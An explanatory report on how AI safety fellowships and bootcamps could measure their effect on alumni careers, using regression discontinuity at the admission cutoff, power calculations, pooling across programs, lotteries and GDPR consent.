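Thomas-Walters proposed comparing alumni who scored just above a program's admission cutoff with applicants who scored just below it. The two groups should have had about the same chance of entering AI safety without the program. If many more of the alumni work in the field 18 months later, the program is a plausible reason. The main obstacle is that one cohort of 20 is far too small.

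### The study step by step

1. The program retrieves the score and decision for every applicant to its past cohorts, leaving out people who already worked in AI safety when they applied.
2. Before anyone looks at careers, the researchers publish a plan that defines the outcome and the analysis. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time AI safety work 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second outcome.
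3. Coders who don't know who got in look up each person's job at 18 months and decide whether it counts.
4. The researchers add the decisions back and compare people on either side of the cutoff.

The first step should be easy for large programs. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as *Where do MATS alumni go?*, already uses application data on 2,104 people. But it measures whether applicants made it into the ranking during selection, not what they did later.

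Without a published plan, a program could run the study privately and release it only if the result was good. One commenter on the audit worried about this. A dated public plan would at least make a missing result noticeable.

The third step matters because many careers are borderline. A coder who knows that an independent researcher attended the fellowship may be more willing to count her. LinkedIn profiles often list the fellowship, so one person should copy each job title and employer, and another should classify them without seeing the profile.

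Counting from the admissions decision gives both groups the same 18 months. If a three-month fellowship starts three months after the decision, its alumni have a year left to find a job. A second check at 36 months would help to identify acceleration. If 50% of alumni and 30% of rejected applicants had safety jobs at 18 months, but 55% and 52% did at 36 months, the program would mostly have helped people start sooner.

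### The jump at the cutoff

Even near the cutoff, admitted applicants have slightly higher scores than rejected ones, and may be slightly more likely to find safety jobs for that reason alone. Regression discontinuity corrects for this. The researchers fit one line relating scores to outcomes among rejected applicants and another among admitted applicants. They then measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. If Y is 1 for someone who works in AI safety and 0 for someone who doesn't, and c is the cutoff, the estimated effect is:

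effect = (expected Y as the score approaches c from above) − (expected Y as the score approaches c from below)

Suppose the cutoff is 65. Among rejected applicants, 20% of those who scored 50 and 30% of those who scored 60 now have safety jobs. Extending that trend to the cutoff gives 35%. Among admitted applicants, the shares are 55% at a score of 70 and 60% at 75, which gives 50% at the cutoff. The jump at the cutoff is therefore 15 percentage points. Comparing people who scored 70 with people who scored 60 would give 25 points, 10 of which come from the difference in scores.

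The method works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. If interviewers raise their favorites from 64 to 65, the people just above the cutoff will differ from those just below it in ways the score doesn't measure. To detect this, researchers can check whether unusually many applicants scored exactly 65 and whether the two groups had similar experience before they applied.

Some admitted applicants will decline, and some rejected ones may get a place later. To account for this, researchers divide the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in attendance, a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity. If passing the cutoff raises the share in safety jobs by 12 percentage points and the share who attend by 80 points, the effect of attending is 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15 points.

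### Dutch grants and Chilean start-ups

Thomas-Walters pointed to two studies of other competitive programs as models. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied Dutch grants for recent PhD graduates. In each competition, every winner scored higher than every unsuccessful applicant. Of those who won by one or two places, 26% later won a mid-career grant from the same funder, compared with 10% of those who missed by one or two places. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in funding than the near-misses, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near-misses.

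The first grant made no visible difference to how much people published or how often others cited them. It did make them more likely to apply for the mid-career grant, as 59% of narrow winners did, compared with 40% of near-misses. Among those who applied, about 44% of the winners and 25% of the near-misses succeeded. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write a better proposal.

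A fellowship could help people get safety jobs because employers trust its name, even if it doesn't make the fellows better researchers. This would still matter to the alumni, but much less to the field. Recording publications as well as jobs could help distinguish this effect from an improvement in research skill.

The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. When other researchers repeated the analysis with 14 funding programs in Europe and North America, they found that 26% of all early winners won a later grant, compared with 15% of all rejected applicants. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the shares were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point difference apparently came from existing differences between the winners and the rejected applicants. A fellowship that compared its alumni with all its rejected applicants could mistake such differences for an effect of the program.

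Start-Up Chile, a government program, gives about 100 start-ups per round roughly $40,000 each and shared office space in Santiago. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, followed 3,258 applicants from seven rounds. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the other applicants to raise money afterward. But when they compared applicants just above and just below the selection cutoff, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no significant effect of the cash and office space on fundraising, size or survival.

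That null result is imprecise. The program often departed from its ranking, and some of the start-ups it chose declined, so passing the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. To estimate the effect of taking part, the effect of passing the cutoff is divided by 0.17, which makes the uncertainty about six times as large. A fellowship whose staff often overrule the scores would have the same problem.

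Some participants also won a place in an entrepreneurship school, which offered monthly progress meetings and introductions to useful people. Judges scored a five-minute pitch, and staff rarely accepted anyone below 3.6. Passing that score raised the chance of a place by about 52 percentage points. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee did find effects here. The school, together with the cash and office space, raised the chance of securing more money by 21 percentage points and roughly doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8.

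These results are less certain than they look, because only 276 start-ups competed for the school and 59 got in. Leaving out a single influential start-up could raise the p-value of the main fundraising result from 0.074 to 0.115, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research. The study is still a useful model because it separates what the program added from what participants achieved.

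### Why 20 people are too few

Suppose a bootcamp compares 20 alumni with 20 near-misses and finds that 50% of the alumni and 30% of the near-misses work in AI safety. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50 points, so the bootcamp might have made a large difference, no difference or a slightly negative one. Even if the true effect were 20 points, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The observed gap would have to be about 30 points to reach significance, so programs that published only their significant results would exaggerate their effects.

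Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 30% with this power takes about 90 people per group. Regression discontinuity needs more people because it estimates each group's outcome at the cutoff, where the group's fitted line ends and there are people on only one side. If scores are spread evenly and the lines are straight, it needs four times as many people as a simple comparison.

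| Share in safety jobs, admitted and rejected | People per group, simple comparison | People per group, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 90 | 360 |
| 40% and 30% | 350 | 1,400 |
| 35% and 30% | 1,370 | 5,500 |

An effect of five points could still make a cheap bootcamp worthwhile, but no single program outside the hubs could detect it. Small programs may have to settle for the simple comparison and accept that a little of the difference comes from the scores.

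*Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, by James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024), illustrates the problem of too small a sample. They surveyed people before EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference, and again about six months later. They compared attendees with people who had contact with the community but didn't attend, looking at changes in 20 measures, such as friends in the movement and job applications to its organizations. The only significant difference was in donations, which fell among non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this was spurious, since the question covered only six months and some Australians donate once a year, before the tax year ends in June.

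The study had only 78 participants. In the comments, a researcher estimated that a study of this size had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on the survey's scales, and that 80% power would take about 200 people per group. The study suggests that the conference didn't transform most attendees, but it can't rule out smaller benefits or large ones for a few people.

The groups also weren't well matched. Attendees began with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for the others. Comparing how much each group changed accounts for a constant difference like this, but keen students and busy professionals might have changed differently even without the conference. Applicants close to the conference's admissions cutoff would probably have been a better comparison group.

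The study cost about A$4,000 and 100 hours of work, or roughly A$10,000 in all. That would be a large expense for a volunteer reading group but not for a fellowship with a budget of millions.

### Pooling small programs

If ML4Good used the 10 people on each side of the cutoff at every bootcamp, it would need nine bootcamps to reach 90 people per group. At 12 bootcamps a year, it could do a simple comparison on its own in less than a year, but a full regression discontinuity would take 36 bootcamps, or three years. WhiteBox, which had 13 fellows in its first cohort, could not do either without other programs.

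Programs can pool their data, but a score of 70 in Manila doesn't mean the same as a score of 70 in London. The researchers should calculate the difference within each program and cohort, then average the differences. Putting everyone into two big groups can create an effect that doesn't exist:

| Program | Admitted, with safety jobs | Rejected, with safety jobs |
|---|---|---|
| London | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
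| Manila | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Combined | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Neither of these invented programs affects whether people get safety jobs. The combined gap appears only because safety jobs are easier to get in London, and London accounts for a larger share of the admitted people than of the rejected ones.

Even a correct average can hide differences between programs. If one program adds 30 points and another of the same size subtracts 10, the average is 10, which would make the second program look beneficial to funders. Large fellowships in hubs would also dominate any pooled result. A funder interested in Europe and Asia would do better to pool similar programs outside the hubs, even if this took longer. The programs would all have to use the same definition of safety work and record whether each person lives in a hub.

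### Noisy scores and unclear cutoffs

Application scores are poor predictors, which helps the comparison. If luck decides whether someone scores 64 or 66, people just above and below a cutoff of 65 should be much alike. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are one person's opinions, but Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also found that pitch scores did little to predict how start-ups later performed, apart from whether they passed the cutoff.

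A bigger problem arises if the scores don't decide who gets in. At MATS, where mentors choose their own fellows, each research stream reviewed its applications separately until summer 2026, so a study of earlier cohorts would need a different cutoff for each stream. With about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, many streams would have only a few people near the cutoff. The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review, so it may be easier to study, but its 18-month results won't be due until late 2027.

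Panelists can also mean different things by the same score. One commenter on the audit, who hires technical staff in industry, described a recruitment round that failed because the panelists had different ideas of a strong candidate and the final score hid this. He suggested checking how much panelists' scores for the same application differed. Programs could do this before they start tracing careers.

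Regression discontinuity works even when a program accepts everyone who meets a fixed standard, as long as nobody adjusts scores to get people over it. Start-Up Chile's school had no formal limit on places, and its cutoff of 3.6 was a fixed standard. Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good objected that its cutoff isn't arbitrary, since a program may accept only those who meet a fixed standard. If 15 of 100 applicants meet it, 15 get in, even if there is room for 25. But the same rater expected little difference between the 15th and 16th applicants, which is what the method requires.

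### Exceptional alumni

The same rater thought that the best three participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. If so, a study comparing the 15th applicant, who was just admitted, with the 16th, who was just rejected, could find almost no effect even if the bootcamp was very valuable. Counting jobs makes this problem worse, since an alumna who founds an organization with 15 staff counts the same as one who becomes a junior analyst.

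Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway, so the program may make more difference to people near the cutoff. Both could be right, because a program might double a borderline applicant's chances of success and only introduce a brilliant one to her future co-founder, yet the introduction could be worth more. Comparing people near the cutoff can't show how much the program helps the best applicants, because none of them were rejected.

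The result therefore helps a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, which depends on what the program does for borderline applicants. To decide whether the program should exist at all, the funder would also have to look closely at its few best alumni and at what they were doing before the program.

### What rejected applicants do next

Many rejected applicants will apply elsewhere, and more than a fifth of the fellows in Clay's data had done at least two fellowships. Suppose half the near-misses get into a similar program and 50% of them find safety jobs, while the other half attend no program and 30% of them find safety jobs. The overall rate for near-misses is then 40%. If 50% of the alumni find safety jobs, the comparison shows a gain of 10 percentage points, although attending a program instead of none adds 20.

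The 10 points are the gain over the applicants' next-best option, which is roughly what a funder needs to know before closing a single program. A funder deciding whether to support fellowships at all needs the 20-point figure. Researchers should record which narrowly rejected applicants attended other programs, and which programs those were, but keep them in the comparison. They were probably among the strongest of the rejected applicants, so leaving them out would make the program look better than it is.

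Some narrowly rejected applicants will also get into the same program later. The researchers should keep everyone in the group set by their first admission decision and adjust for later attendance as described above.

Rejection can itself change a career. The Dutch applicants who narrowly missed a grant applied less often for the next one, although they hadn't left academia. Suppose 35% of borderline applicants would enter AI safety if a fellowship didn't exist, but rejection discourages some of them and lowers the rate to 30%. If 50% of the alumni enter, the comparison shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but the fellowship raised the rate by only 15 points among those it admitted. The other 5 points come from the lower rate among those it rejected. Bol and colleagues suggested telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would take a fellowship almost no effort.

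The comparison also can't detect when alumni take jobs that narrowly rejected applicants would otherwise have had. Each such hire widens the gap between the groups by two people without adding anyone to the field.

### Admitting some applicants by lottery

A lottery among applicants of similar quality would remove much of the guesswork. A bootcamp with 20 places could admit its 10 best applicants, then draw the other 10 at random from the next 20. The winners and losers would differ only by chance, so the researchers wouldn't need to fit any lines. Nine bootcamps would provide 90 people per group, whereas a regression discontinuity would need 36 bootcamps.

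Fodor and Tidmarsh proposed something similar for large conferences, with about 60 borderline applicants and places for half of them. If the rates in the two groups were 50% and 30%, a study with 30 people per group would have only about a 36% chance of producing a significant result, so several conferences would have to take part.

A lottery should lower the quality of those admitted only slightly if scores are as noisy as they seem. In the bootcamp example, the average rank of the last 10 people admitted would go from 15.5 to 20.5 out of perhaps 130 applicants. But a lottery can only be used for future cohorts, so Kidd's objections about delay and mentors would apply.

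Applicants may also feel it is unfair to lose a place to someone with a lower score. One commenter on the audit thought they would accept this if the program explained the rules in advance and admitted its rankings were uncertain. He also suggested giving those who missed out a certificate saying they had qualified. This would be kind, but it might help them find jobs and so reduce the program's measured effect.

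A lottery limited to borderline applicants still can't show how the program affects its strongest applicants. A lottery among all applicants would, but it has serious drawbacks. An attendee of the Australian conference pointed out that random exclusions could remove speakers and volunteers, making the event worse for everyone else. Similarly, a bootcamp that rejected its three most promising applicants to measure its effect on them might lose them.

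### Consent and European data protection

Applicants give a fellowship their data so it can decide whether to admit them. Studying their careers two years later is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends that programs either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document why their legitimate interest in the study outweighs the applicants' interest in privacy. The researchers should replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals.

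The second option comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers programs based in the EU and some outside it that recruit there. The UK has a similar law. The GDPR is fairly permissive toward scientific research with proper safeguards, but a program's evaluation of itself may not qualify, which is another reason to involve a university. Coded data remains personal data as long as someone can match the codes to names. Researchers who look people up on LinkedIn must generally tell them, with some exceptions for research, and people can object.

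European programs may also have erased their rejected applicants' scores, because the GDPR requires organizations to delete personal data they no longer need. A program that has done this would have to start the comparison with its next cohort.

Asking for consent afterward could ruin the comparison because rejected applicants have little reason to reply. In Chile, 72% of participants answered the program's survey, but only 9% of all applicants answered an earlier one from Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee. The researchers therefore relied largely on what they could find online. A commenter on the audit suggested paying each rejected applicant $50 to answer. For 90 narrowly rejected applicants, that would cost at most $4,500, about the price of three places at an ML4Good bootcamp.

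The application form would be a better place to ask everyone for permission to track their careers, because nobody knows the result yet. Successful and unsuccessful applicants would then be equally likely to agree. The permission box must be optional, and the form should make clear that leaving it blank won't affect the decision.

ML4Good says it will aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort, but it may have missed the chance to add this box to its autumn 2026 application form. The form for people re-applying closed on July 12, more than a month before the director announced the plan. If the main form closed around the same time and didn't mention research, ML4Good will have to write to the applicants it turned down or rely on legitimate interests. It could still add the box for the following cohort.
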